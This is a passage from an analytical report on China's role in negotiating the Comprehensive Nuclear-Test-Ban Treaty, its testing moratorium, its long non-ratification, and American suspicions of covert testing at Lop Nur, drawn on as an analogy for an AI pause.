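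China succeeded in keeping evidence from spies out of inspection requests, but it lost most of its other points. Under Article IV of the treaty, a request may use only technical information obtained in line with international law, but a member can rely on data from its own instruments alone. *The Return of Nuclear Testing* (Alam and Singh, 2026) lists the equal standing of such national data and data from the treaty's monitoring system among the disappointments that Sha expressed afterwards.

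The United States originally wanted an inspection to go ahead automatically unless two-thirds of the council voted against it. China wanted two-thirds, or 34 members, to vote in favour. On 28 June the Dutch chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, issued a draft that required a simple majority of 26. Sha replied that China could not have inspectors "coming and going like international tourists", and on 1 August he proposed 30 votes. Under the last three rules, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. So 18 unwilling members could have stopped an inspection under China's original demand, 22 under its compromise and 26 under Ramaker's draft.

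The United States had urged everyone to accept Ramaker's text unchanged, and Holum complained that it already protected states from inspection more than necessary. China nevertheless won a requirement in the final treaty that 30 votes are needed to approve an inspection. It secured this in the last three weeks of the talks, after it had finished testing.

### Which states had to join

China also insisted that the ban should take effect only when every state able to conduct a nuclear explosion had joined. Zou counts eight such states: the five declared powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. China opposed a waiver clause, which could have let the treaty take effect without some of them. The negotiators ended up with a list of 44 states. Sha told Heilmann (2016), in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*, that they arrived at that number using International Atomic Energy Agency data on which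 countries had nuclear capabilities.

India was the state China had most reason to worry about, a neighbour and rival that had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan also wanted the treaty to take effect only if India ratified it. Its ambassador said that if one of the eight nuclear-capable states kept a right to test, the other seven would too. India objected strongly to this condition and blocked consensus in Geneva. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

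China got the entry-into-force rule it wanted, and the treaty is still not in force thirty years later. Holum acknowledged at the time that many states thought the rule would neuter the treaty, so China might have chosen it to avoid ever being bound. But the demand makes sense without that motive, because a ban that applied to China and not to India would have been a bad bargain for Beijing.

### The moratorium and the signature

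For about a year China had insisted that it would keep testing until the treaty took effect. On 8 June 1996 it announced that it would conduct one more test and then begin a moratorium. As The Independent pointed out, this meant that testing would end earlier, around the date of signature. Sha's *Letter Dated 10 June 1996 from the Head of the Delegation* (1996) contains the full announcement, in which the Foreign Ministry said that the last test would "ensure the safety of its nuclear weapons", a claim that outsiders could not check. Zou writes that China announced the moratorium partly to convince other states that it would sign on time.

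The announcement did little to soften the reaction to that day's test. According to the United Nations' *Delegates at Disarmament Conference Regret Chinese Nuclear Test, Urge Restraint* (1996), New Zealand found the explosion all the more disappointing because every other nuclear power was observing a moratorium. Switzerland welcomed the concession on peaceful explosions but regretted the test two days later.

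On 29 July China tested for the last time and issued the moratorium statement, which Sha circulated in his *Letter Dated 29 July 1996 from the Head of the Delegation* (1996). The government said it had established "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force" and that stopping tests was a step towards disarmament. It asked the major powers to give up nuclear deterrence and cut their arsenals, all nuclear states to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and states with nuclear weapons abroad to bring them home. It also asked all countries not to deploy destabilising space weapons or missile defences, and to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear weapons.

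China did not make its moratorium conditional on any of these appeals, or on other states continuing not to test. Clinton's 1993 extension of the American moratorium had been more guarded. But the Chinese government did not define a nuclear test in its statement, which left room for argument about whether very small explosions counted. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1996) expressed regret about the test and welcomed the moratorium, noting that all five declared nuclear powers had now publicly committed to stop testing.

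China signed the treaty on 24 September, 57 days after its last test. In a statement that day, the government repeated its support for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. Sha had already expressed regret that the treaty contained no promise by the nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons first, and he would still have preferred a two-thirds vote for inspections. Zou considers the text generally balanced and the best the negotiators could have achieved.

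### Whether China prolonged the talks

A state that wants to finish its tests before a ban can test faster or try to delay the ban. Johnson thinks China tried to delay it. Many non-aligned states wanted a treaty by April 1995, in time for the conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In mid-1994 the Mexican chairman of the talks, Miguel Marín Bosch, prepared a clean draft to speed up the talks. France, Britain and China opposed it before anyone had seen it, and he gave up. Chinese delegates often complained of being rushed, and they treated China's promise of a treaty "no later than 1996" as also meaning no earlier than 1996. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), published during the talks, gave the same explanation, that China wanted to continue testing.

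If negotiators had finished the treaty by April 1995 and China had stopped testing then, China would not have carried out the last four of its nine tests. But China's opposition was probably not decisive. France objected much more loudly and threatened to leave the talks, because it wanted to keep its options open until its presidential election in May 1995. Johnson doubts that Marín Bosch could have sped up the talks against the opposition of both countries. The US Congress had also set September 1996 as its target date, so many negotiators were already working towards it.

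The dates of China's concessions are also suggestive.

| Date | Diplomacy | Nearest Chinese test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1993 | China promises to work for a treaty "no later than 1996" | Same day |
| Mid-1994 | China, France and Britain oppose an early draft | 10 June |
| 11 May 1995 | Non-Proliferation Treaty conference sets a 1996 deadline for the test ban | Four days later |
| August 1995 | The United States and France accept zero yield | 17 August |
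| 6 June 1996 | China accepts a temporary ban on peaceful explosions, drops its no-first-use article and allows a limited role for foreign technical data | Two days later |
| 29 July 1996 | China declares a moratorium | Same day, its last |
| 1 August 1996 | China proposes 30 votes for inspections | Three days earlier |
| 24 September 1996 | China signs | 57 days earlier |

The United States and France accepted zero yield in August 1995. China did not make its main concession on the scope of the ban, which concerned peaceful explosions, until June 1996, when it had two tests left. Sha said then that his government had made "a political decision to participate in earnest", a phrase that Canada's delegate quoted approvingly at the Conference on Disarmament. It suggests that China had not been fully in earnest before. Peaceful explosions would have been a convenient issue to stall on, since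 China had no programme that needed them.

But China's behaviour in August suggests that it was not only playing for time. It had finished testing and had nothing more to gain from delay, yet it reopened the chairman's draft to get its 30 votes. "Neither 28 June nor 29 July is the end of the world", Sha told the conference. China evidently cared about inspections for their own sake, and its fear of foreign spying was probably sincere.

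Diplomacy also affected China's testing schedule, though only slightly. According to Johnson, Chinese military planners had meant to test in early May 1995, during the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. Diplomats from the other nuclear powers claimed credit for getting China to wait until the conference ended.

China therefore seems to have helped delay the treaty while it was testing and then helped finish it on time. This matters for an AI pause because states that may want to use the notice period also partly determine its length.

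### Why China signed

One explanation is that China signed because it had completed the tests it needed. This fits the timing well, but it explains less well why China accepted a ban of unlimited duration when it could have stopped testing and kept the right to resume.

Some Chinese weapons scientists resented this. In 2002 Kulacki heard one of them, who had played a key role in the test programme, speak at a Beijing institute belonging to China's weapons laboratories. The scientist argued that the United States and Russia had wanted the ban to lock in their lead over China, not for moral or environmental reasons. Kulacki adds that designers learn less from each additional test. So the superpowers gave up much less by stopping than China did.

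The scientist was probably right about the lead, but China's leaders also had to consider what would happen if they refused to sign. Without China the treaty could not enter into force, and the Americans and Russians might well have resumed testing with their much larger and better-funded laboratories. Holum told the conference that the ban would stop the United States from building new types of nuclear weapons. Sha likewise said twenty years later that the treaty had stopped the "qualitative arms race" among the nuclear powers. For a country that wanted only enough weapons to retaliate, that may have been worth more than a few more tests.

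China also hoped to restrain India and Pakistan, which is why it cared so much about the rule on who had to join. Both countries tested anyway in 1998, but China could not have known they would when it signed. Its insistence on the rule suggests that it took the possibility of Indian tests seriously.

Fear of isolation is another possible reason. In the best-known case for this view, *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues that China accepted a real military sacrifice largely out of concern for its image. By early 1996 China was alone. Another record of the Conference on Disarmament shows Austria's delegate appealing to it as the only country that still intended to test. Zou also writes that China wished to go along with the trend of the modern world.

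The best evidence that such concerns could change Chinese policy comes from Sha's account of the 1995 conference. He says Beijing decided at the last minute to support extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty for only 25 years, although he had spent years working for an indefinite extension. He says he got the decision reversed, partly by pointing out that many developing countries friendly to China were sponsoring the indefinite extension and that it would be "politically wrong" to oppose them. Sha was recalling these events two decades later and gives himself the leading part, so his account needs some caution. But if it is roughly accurate, the argument helped change Chinese policy on a closely related question sixteen months before China signed the test ban.

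Foreign criticism had not stopped the tests. China's leaders may have been willing to put up with it for a few years because they knew when it would end. Refusing to sign the treaty would have brought indefinite criticism and grouped China with India, Bhutan and Libya, the three states that voted against the treaty at the United Nations.

China's promise at the 1995 conference probably mattered less. The participants agreed to complete the test ban by 1996 as part of the deal that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, and breaking that deal could have angered the states that had given up nuclear weapons for good. But in October 1993 China had already promised to work for a treaty by 1996, so the conference only reinforced an existing commitment. The agreement also called for restraint in testing, but China kept testing.

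Zou also stresses economic development. Chinese leaders had put it ahead of military spending for years, and they wanted a peaceful international environment for it. This explanation is close to the official line but plausible, and it helps explain why the government could overrule weapons designers who wanted more tests.

Finally, signing may have seemed to commit China to little, because the treaty would not fully bind it until all 44 states had ratified. China gave up more with the moratorium. If it had kept to its earlier position that it could test until the treaty took effect, it could still claim that right today.

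## Thirty years as a signatory that has not ratified

Chinese leaders at first treated ratification of the test ban as imminent. On 26 March 1999 President Jiang Zemin promised to submit the treaty "very soon" to the National People's Congress, the legislature that must approve it, according to the Acronym Institute (1999). He repeated the promise in a newspaper article in June, the month after American-led NATO forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Carnegie Endowment (1999), an American research institute, thought China might therefore ratify that year, but warned that tension with the United States could delay even the submission.

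### The promises to ratify

In early October 1999 Sha Zukang told a conference in Vienna that his government would try to speed up ratification. According to FAS's *China to Speed up Ratification Process of CTBT, Official Says* (1999), he said this would follow a full review of the treaty and the international security environment. On 13 October the US Senate rejected the treaty. Sha then told the state newspaper China Daily that Chinese ratification was "only a matter of time" but that American approval would "facilitate" it, The Independent's *China test ban treaty* (1999) reported. He added that China would not test while the treaty was before its legislature.

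In October 2000 the defence white paper *China's National Defense in 2000* (2000) announced that the government had "formally submitted" the treaty to the congress. It said the government was still committed to early ratification despite the Senate vote and the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998. The submission therefore took place between June 1999 and October 2000. *China assures UN of ratifying CTBT soon*, a news agency report in Dawn, dates it to 1999 but gets the year of the Senate vote wrong.

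That report covers another Vienna conference, in September 2003, where Chinese officials were most hopeful. They said the nuclear disputes with North Korea and Iran had led them to double their efforts to ratify. The conference's secretary-general, Wolfgang Hoffman, expected China to ratify before long, but the Foreign Ministry in Beijing could not say when.

No vote followed, and China does not appear to have ever announced a date for one. In a position paper, *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010), the Foreign Ministry still promised to "continue to promote the ratification". Chinese delegates told international conferences that the necessary work was under way "in a serious and orderly fashion", according to Weitz's *CTBT Holdouts* (2012).

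More recently the government has dropped even this promise from its main statements on the treaty. The paragraph on the test ban in its November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), supports the treaty's early entry into force and mentions preparations to implement it in China, but not ratification. The same is true of the passage on the treaty in the Foreign Ministry's April 2026 report, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). China's policy has not formally changed, since the treaty cannot enter into force unless China ratifies it, but a government that expected to ratify soon would probably mention it.

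### The American and Russian records

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed considering it until the administration submitted certain other agreements to the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). The Senate eventually voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The 48 votes in favor were far short of the two-thirds majority required for approval.

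No president since has put the treaty to another vote. George W. Bush did not want it. Barack Obama promised in April 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the briefing for Congress, notes that his administration never pressed for a vote. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification. Joe Biden nominally reversed that position but did little to act on the change, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty untested by time", 2026).

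Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, without waiting for the United States, and revoked its ratification in October 2023. Russian officials presented the revocation as a response to the United States having failed to ratify for more than two decades, and warned that Russia was ready to test again if the United States did, according to *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026). Russia is still a signatory and has kept its domestic laws on implementing the treaty.

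By late October 1999, 26 of the 44 Annex 2 states had ratified. The number later reached 36, then fell to 35 when Russia withdrew its ratification. Of the remaining nine, only India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*). But Tonga isn't an Annex 2 state, so its ratification brought the treaty no closer to entering into force.

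### Whether China is waiting for the United States

Sha made the best-known case for this explanation in a newspaper article, *US can untie the nuclear knot* (2014). He wrote that in his personal opinion the congress hesitated because of American behaviour, and that China "would definitely follow" if the United States ratified. Alam and Singh, two Indian analysts, go further, writing that China asks the United States to ratify first.

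China's leaders have most likely chosen not to ask the congress for a vote. Weitz points out that the congress normally approves whatever national security legislation comes before it, so it is unlikely to be the obstacle. Lack of time can't explain a delay of a quarter of a century either, because the congress's Standing Committee, which handles treaties, usually meets every two months.

Chinese diplomats have sometimes denied that China's ratification depends on America's. At the 2003 conference the delegation said, "Ratification is not connected with American ratification," and suggested that China might help to persuade Washington by ratifying. In its 2000 white paper, the government set no American condition for ratifying the test ban, but it cited American missile defence and space weapons as reasons not to give priority to talks on a treaty to ban the production of material for nuclear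 weapons. So the government was willing to link arms control to American conduct in public.

If China were simply waiting for the United States to ratify, its own promises to ratify should have been strongest when American ratification looked likely. This fits early 1999, when Clinton was pressing for a vote, and China's silence in 2025. It does not fit 2003, when Chinese officials were most optimistic even though Washington had indicated that it had no intention of ratifying. But promises are easy to make, so their timing is weak evidence either way.

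China may also want to keep the option of testing. Weitz reports that some Chinese analysts thought China might need more tests to develop warheads that could get past American missile defences. Others wanted China to ratify before the United States, because American opponents of the treaty used China's failure to ratify as an argument against it.

These motives are compatible. If Chinese leaders are unsure whether they will need more tests, American inaction gives them a respectable reason to put off deciding whether to ratify. That inaction is probably a large part of why China hasn't ratified, but Sha's confidence that China would ratify if the United States did is stronger than the evidence supports.

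### What China would gain or lose by ratifying first

Ratifying first would cost China little in law, because the full treaty would still not bind it until the other missing states had joined.

Ratifying could have a greater political disadvantage, because China would find it more embarrassing to test again. Alam and Singh think China would probably need new tests to develop much lighter or substantially different warheads, although it can keep using proven designs and run subcritical experiments. They report that fallout from a Chinese test in 1976 indicated that the primary contained about 7 kilograms of plutonium, compared with an American average of 4. They also cite a Chinese commentator who saw a possible American return to testing as an opportunity for China to fill the gaps left by its short test programme. If China had ratified, it could still take that opportunity by revoking its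 ratification, as Russia has done, but it would face more criticism.

By ratifying first, China would also give up some bargaining power. A Bush-era study by Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, found that other countries saw the United States as the key to further ratifications and thought China also played a significant role. China could offer its ratification in exchange for an American one. Russia ratified without such an exchange, and the United States had still not ratified 23 years later.

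In return for ratifying, China would improve its reputation and make its claim to support the treaty more credible. Ratifying might also put pressure on India, where opponents of the treaty cite China's failure to ratify as a reason to stay out. Weitz mentions speculation among Indian analysts that India would join if it were the last country preventing entry into force. Pakistan has said it would join only if India did. But India also objects to the treaty for other reasons, including its lack of a commitment to nuclear disarmament, so China couldn't count on India and Pakistan ratifying too.

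Ratifying at the same time as the United States would be less risky for China than ratifying first. The Diplomat's *Want US-China Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) recommended this partly because the two governments could do it without discussing the size of China's arsenal, which Beijing refuses to negotiate over. In April 2026 Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, called for China, Russia and the United States to ratify together, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The current obstacle is American policy. In 2025 the United States told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it "is not currently pursuing CTBT ratification".

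### What China has done as a signatory

China has agreed to host 11 of the 321 stations in the International Monitoring System and a laboratory for analysing radioactive samples. By April 2026 the CTBTO had certified that six of China's stations met its technical standards. The table combines the Foreign Ministry's report with Alam and Singh's list.

| Type of station | Location | Status in early 2026 |
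|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Hailar, Lanzhou | Certified |
| Auxiliary seismic | Xi'an, Shanghai | Built; certification began in October 2025 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Baijiatuan, Kunming | Built |
| Radionuclide (radioactive particles and gases) | Beijing, Guangzhou, Lanzhou | Certified |
| Infrasound (very low-frequency sound in the air) | Kunming | Certified in August 2025 |
| Infrasound | Beijing | Site selection under way |

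The CTBTO did not certify the first Chinese stations until December 2016, twenty years after China signed, and a decade later China still had no site for the last one. The two sources also disagree about the laboratory, which the ministry calls complete but Alam and Singh list as planned. The network sends its data to a centre in Vienna for analysis, but American officials have accused China of interrupting some of these transmissions.

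The ministry also reports that China has been the second-largest contributor since 2020 and has always paid in full and on time. Chinese representatives have attended every meeting of the CTBTO's preparatory commission and every conference on bringing the treaty into force. They have helped write the manual for on-site inspections, and in October 2024 China co-hosted a workshop in Beijing for national data centres. At the United Nations, China has voted for the resolution supporting the treaty. This is China's own account. Other governments could easily check most of it, but the ministry's claim that China has done nothing contrary to the treaty is much harder to verify.

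China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that it does not object to inspections in principle. According to the 2025 white paper, international inspectors had carried out 701 inspections in China under the convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. But China itself declared most of these sites, and it may be much less willing to let inspectors into a nuclear test site that a rival has accused it of using.

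A signatory can receive monitoring data and take part in the preparatory commission without ratifying, so China already has much of the influence and information that membership would bring. In an article republished by the European Leadership Network, Sha argued that China had done as much to bring the treaty into force as the states that had ratified it. This is hard to accept, because the one thing the treaty requires from China is ratification, which no other country can do for it.

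### What changes because the treaty is not in force

The main practical consequence is that no state can demand an on-site inspection, because the treaty's Executive Council, which would vote on one, does not yet exist. States also cannot use the treaty's formal procedure for asking one another to explain suspicious events. As Liang reports, Floyd said in February 2026 that the treaty provides ways to deal with explosions too small for the monitoring system to identify, but only once the treaty is in force.

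The treaty therefore gives the United States no right to send inspectors to Lop Nur to check its allegation about June 2020, nor China any right to send them to the American test site in Nevada. Both governments helped create this situation by not ratifying. China could still invite foreign experts to Lop Nur, and Mukhatzhanova and Alvira suggest that the nuclear powers consult one another about activity at their former test sites.

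The monitoring network operates even though the treaty has not taken effect, and it has detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. If negotiators of an AI pause made inspections depend on ratification by every important state, they too could end up with monitoring from a distance but no right to visit a suspicious site.

The United States, like China, has signed the treaty but not ratified it. An American president who wanted to ratify would need the votes of about two-thirds of the Senate, which both Clinton and Obama failed to get. China's leaders could probably secure approval within months. For most of the past thirty years, the failure to ratify has therefore been more clearly the government's choice in China than in the United States.

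Since 2025 the American government has opposed the treaty more openly than China has. That year it cast the only vote against the test ban resolution in the UN committee, shortly after President Trump promised to resume testing. China says it supports the treaty but has not ratified it, which would bring the treaty closer to entering into force.

### The thirtieth year

On 11 February 2026, five days after the United States accused China of a secret test, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called on Washington to renew the five nuclear-weapon states' commitment to a testing moratorium. China would give up little, since it says it is keeping its own moratorium anyway. A joint promise would be much quicker than ratification and would make it more awkward for Trump to resume testing. But like China's moratorium, it would probably lack inspections and a definition of a nuclear test.

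The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened in late April. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira judged beforehand that it could not criticise any particular country over testing. The European Union wanted states to express strong regret that Russia had withdrawn its ratification of the test ban, but the non-aligned states were reluctant to criticise Russia and certain not to criticise China on the basis of American claims. The non-aligned states had their own text condemning moves towards new tests, but European governments would hesitate to support it because it was aimed at the United States. The two analysts thought a general appeal to keep the moratoria was possible, but that American opposition might prevent even a call for the test ban to enter into force. The conference had made such a call in 2010, the last time it agreed on a final document.

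Tonga ratified the CTBT in July amid an outcry over a Chinese missile test in the Pacific. The missile could carry a nuclear weapon but had a dummy warhead. The treaty does not restrict such tests because it bans only nuclear explosions.

On 31 August the UN General Assembly held a meeting on nuclear testing, ten days before the thirtieth anniversary of its adoption of the treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, warned that any new test could set off tests by other states and an arms race, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Floyd told the meeting that states had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. This suggests the norm against testing has been strong even without a treaty in force, though his count can't include unconfirmed secret tests.

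## American suspicions about Lop Nur up to 2025

Within three years of China's moratorium, some American officials suspected that China was still testing. In 1999 the Cox committee, which had investigated the leak of W-88 secrets, wrote that tests for China's next generation of thermonuclear warheads "may be continuing" at Lop Nur. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, quotes this as early support for the charge, though the committee did not rule out that China had stopped.

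That year the State Department made the milder claim that China had started a programme at Lop Nur to check that its weapons were safe and reliable. According to the analyst Jeffrey Lewis in Arms Control Wonk's *Subcritical Testing at Lop Nor* (2009), the US National Academies suggested that this would include subcritical experiments, which the test ban allows.

### Subcritical experiments and very small tests

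In April 2001 American intelligence agencies detected test preparations at Lop Nur. Some analysts thought China was preparing a low-yield nuclear test, and others a subcritical experiment. Someone leaked the dispute to the journalist Bill Gertz. China then apparently held three tests of some kind in June and July and a fourth in December. Seismic stations recorded nothing, and American aircraft that sample the air found no gas from a chain reaction. Lewis considers this persuasive but not conclusive evidence that the experiments were subcritical.

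Lewis also compared satellite images of the tunnels where China had tested in the 1990s. An image from 2000 showed four areas with tunnel entrances, and one from 2005 showed a fifth. If China had dug a new tunnel for subcritical experiments beside the old ones, that would explain why some analysts expected a nuclear test. But he could not show that the tunnel existed by 2001.

China had a good safety reason to do such work in the desert. According to a declassified American intelligence report from 1995, a hydronuclear experiment got out of control at a Chinese laboratory in 1993 and contaminated part of the building. In such an experiment, the nuclear material goes slightly past the critical point and releases a tiny yield. The report suggested that the accident may have led China to move this work to Lop Nur. The report also shows that before the moratorium China was doing experiments that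 the zero-yield reading would forbid.

A subcritical experiment and a very small nuclear test both need a tunnel, drilling equipment, high explosives and instruments. They differ in whether the plutonium sustains a chain reaction for a tiny fraction of a second, which no satellite can photograph. American scientists hold their own subcritical experiments in tunnels at the former test site in Nevada, where NPR journalists visited the test chamber in 2024 (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). In Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Test Sites Are Too Damn Busy* (2023), Lewis pointed out that miners in Nevada had worked around the clock to add more than 1,000 square feet to the underground laboratory. Chinese analysts looking at Nevada from above would see much the same activity that worries Americans at Lop Nur.

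The United States, however, announces its experiments. Lewis wrote in 2009 that only the United States and Russia admitted to holding any. If China also announced any it held, American analysts would at least have an innocent explanation to compare with what they saw.

### How the American charge changed

In May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, raised concerns about Lop Nur in a speech. The U.S. State Department took them up that August in *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2019), its required annual report to Congress on whether other governments are keeping their arms control commitments. The department wrote that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018".

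The phrase "tests or experiments" could also cover subcritical work, so it is not necessarily an accusation of cheating. The department concluded only that the signs at the site "raise questions" about whether China was keeping to zero yield. It was much blunter about Russia, which it said had conducted tests "that have created nuclear yield".

The department did not find China in violation, but its own rules left little room for that finding. It generally uses "violation" only for breaches of legal obligations, and it treats a moratorium as a political promise. The harshest finding available was that a state had not adhered to its promise, which the department concluded about Russia but not about China.

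The charge grew stronger in April 2020, when the department said in a summary of that year's findings that China had maintained "a high level of activity" at Lop Nur throughout 2019, and that this and other signs "raise concerns". The Wall Street Journal went further, reporting that China might be secretly holding very small nuclear tests. But the same story, which Fox Business republished as *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*, said the department presented no proof.

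Several specialists thought the press had overstated the evidence. According to The Diplomat's *What's Behind US Concerns About Possible Chinese Nuclear Testing* (2020), a close reading of the summary does not directly support the newspaper's claim. Loftis's *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report* (2020) stressed that the United States had not concluded that China held any covert or yield-producing test in 2019. In *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control* (2020), Rebecca Hersman, a nuclear policy specialist at the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing "dispositive" in the public evidence but noted that the classified version of the report might contain more.

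The department softened the charge in April 2021, in its first such report under President Biden. Bugos and Masterson (2021) pointed out in *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* that the department dropped some of its earlier evidence and did not repeat its claim that China had probably carried out tests or experiments. The 2021 report covered 2020, so this is surprising if the government already had good evidence of the test it now says China held in June of that year. But the department keeps some findings for its classified reports, and officials may have reached their conclusion later.

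The public wording then changed little. In 2022 the State Department found no new problems but still had concerns about Lop Nur, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. The U.S. State Department (2024) again reported no new issues but said it "remains concerned". It added that American officials had pressed China at a meeting in November 2023 for more openness about nuclear weapons. The U.S. State Department (2025) kept almost the same wording on China's moratorium. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military did not mention nuclear testing, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026).

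President Trump was less cautious. He told CBS News in November 2025 that "China does test" and that countries tested deep underground, where others would feel only "a little bit of a vibration". He offered no evidence, and Chinese officials responded by reaffirming the moratorium.

Politics may have affected how strongly officials stated the accusation. In May 2020 senior members of the first Trump administration were discussing whether to resume American testing, and a Chinese violation would have given them a justification. But the Biden administration kept the basic concern for four years and had no obvious use for a pretext, so the concern was probably sincere.

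### The evidence and the replies

The department gave five grounds for suspicion in its public reports, but only in 2020 did it give all of them.

| Ground for suspicion | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible preparation to operate the site all year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of openness about testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explosive containment chambers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extensive excavation | No | Yes | No |
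| Blocked data from monitoring stations | No | Yes | No |

China denied the charges in general terms. Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian called them "totally unfounded countercharges that confuse right and wrong", according to the Associated Press' *China denies U.S. allegations it's testing nuclear weapons*. Tate (2020) reported that he also said he would not dignify them with a response. Outsiders therefore had to work out possible innocent explanations themselves.

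Year-round operation is the weakest ground for suspicion, because a site open all year can hold more experiments of any kind, including legal ones. The department also described only a "possible preparation" for year-round operation. Lewis thought in 2023 that Russia might also be planning to run its Arctic test site all year.

Excavation is slightly stronger evidence, because nuclear tests need new tunnels. But subcritical experiments need them too, and a government that wants to be ready in case a rival tests first would also dig in advance.

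The containment chambers could be for legal subcritical experiments or illegal hydronuclear ones. In either case, a chamber contains the blast and keeps plutonium from contaminating the tunnel, which would have been an obvious precaution after the accident of 1993. A chamber could hold only a very small explosion, so the chambers are not evidence of tests with yields of hundreds of tons. Hydronuclear experiments would also be of limited benefit to China. According to Liang, an experiment just past the critical point can help with safety tests, some problems in computer models and some simple fission designs.

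China is secretive about Lop Nur, but it was once more open. Physicists from the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos visited the site ten times between 1990 and 2001, according to *Physics Today*'s *Transparency for nuclear weapons test sites*. The visits were meant to be mutual, but a Chinese delegation had trouble with its permission after arriving in the United States. The United States later invited the other four nuclear powers to Nevada to start talks on openness. The article also describes a way to settle the question without revealing much about weapon designs. After an experiment, inspectors could measure the radioactivity that neutrons had created in the chamber to work out how much fission had taken place. If China's experiments are subcritical, these measurements could clear it, though it might refuse them simply to keep Americans out of a military base.

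The State Department's most specific claim was that China had often blocked data from its monitoring stations to the CTBTO's centre in Vienna. The gaps affected seismic and radioactivity measurements, according to The Week's *State Department is reportedly concerned China is conducting nuclear tests*. Bugos and Masterson note that the CTBTO disputed the claim. It receives the data, so it was well placed to know. The department did not mention blocked data in its 2021 report.

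Even if China interrupted the data, that would not show that it was hiding a test. Stations can stop transmitting because of faults or disputes over how to run them. Outages that coincided with activity in the tunnels would be much more suspicious, but the department gave no dates in its public charge that could be compared with that activity. Blocking Chinese stations would also be a poor way to hide an explosion, because at least one station in Kazakhstan can pick up small tremors from Lop Nur.

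### The growth of the test site

The best public evidence about Lop Nur comes from Renny Babiarz, a former satellite-image analyst at the Pentagon's National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. *A New Tunnel Is Spotted At A Chinese Nuclear Test Site* (Brumfiel, 2021) reported that in July 2021 Babiarz, then at a private imagery company, identified a possible new tunnel and new roads there. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington declined to discuss the site but said that China "stays committed to the nuclear testing moratorium" (Michigan Public, 2021).

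In December 2023, The New York Times published a much fuller account of his work, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *China quietly rebuilds secretive base for nuclear test*.

| Date of images | What they showed |
|---|---|
| By 2017 | A fenced modern complex with a bunker suitable for high explosives |
| 2018 | Expansion of an air base with a runway three miles long |
| 2020 | Extensive new digging at a main horizontal tunnel |
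| Early 2021 | Road-building machines and a new road into the hills |
| July and August 2021 | A drilling rig almost 90 feet tall, with drill pipes and a pit of lubricating fluid |
| 2022 | A second drilling site, with its equipment carefully covered |

Babiarz also found more than 30 new or renovated buildings at a support base, and what looked like a training site for drilling crews. Researchers at the University of Tokyo's ROLES project found similar signs with radar satellites. They date the construction to 2017 and the new horizontal tunnels to 2021 at the latest, and report possible work in the area with vertical shafts.

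The shafts matter most because they are hard to explain as preparation for subcritical experiments. Patrick Rowe, who once directed drilling at the Nevada test site, said the Americans had never used vertical shafts for such experiments because drilling them cost too much. Babiarz estimated that the first new shaft would go down at least a third of a mile, or about 1,760 feet. American testers used a rule of thumb for how deep to bury a device so that the ground would contain the explosion:

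depth in feet = 400 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3)

By this rule, a shaft of that depth could contain about 85 kilotons, though the rock at Lop Nur may differ from Nevada's. The monitoring system can detect explosions of about half a kiloton, so China could not hide an 85-kiloton test.

The shafts therefore suggest preparation for large tests that the world would notice, while the tunnels and chambers could be used for secret tests too small for outsiders to identify. The shafts are strong evidence that China wants to be able to resume testing, but a state could prepare for large tests without conducting secret ones, so they are weak evidence that China has cheated since 1996.

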